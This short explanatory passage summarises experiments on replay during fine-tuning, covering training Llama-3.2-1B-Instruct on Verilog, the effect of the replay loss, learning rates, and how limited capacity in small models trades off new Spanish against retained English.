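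They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The penalty almost eliminated losses on three general-knowledge tests, whether they used generated text or public data from another model. But when they trained Llama in the ordinary way to predict the public data, it forgot more than it did without replay, perhaps because it had to learn yet another kind of text. The choice of replay loss can therefore matter as much as the data.

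Replay also made training faster by allowing higher learning rates without much forgetting, but it could not make up for a lack of capacity. A model with 6 million weights could learn more Spanish without getting worse at English if it had first trained on 20 tokens per weight. After 17,000 tokens per weight, it had little spare capacity, and any gain in Spanish made its English worse. Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million weights and a single new task, so they don't show how well replay works over a long series of tasks in a large model. Matching the old model's probabilities also preserves its mistakes, including any shortcuts, unless the new data correct them.
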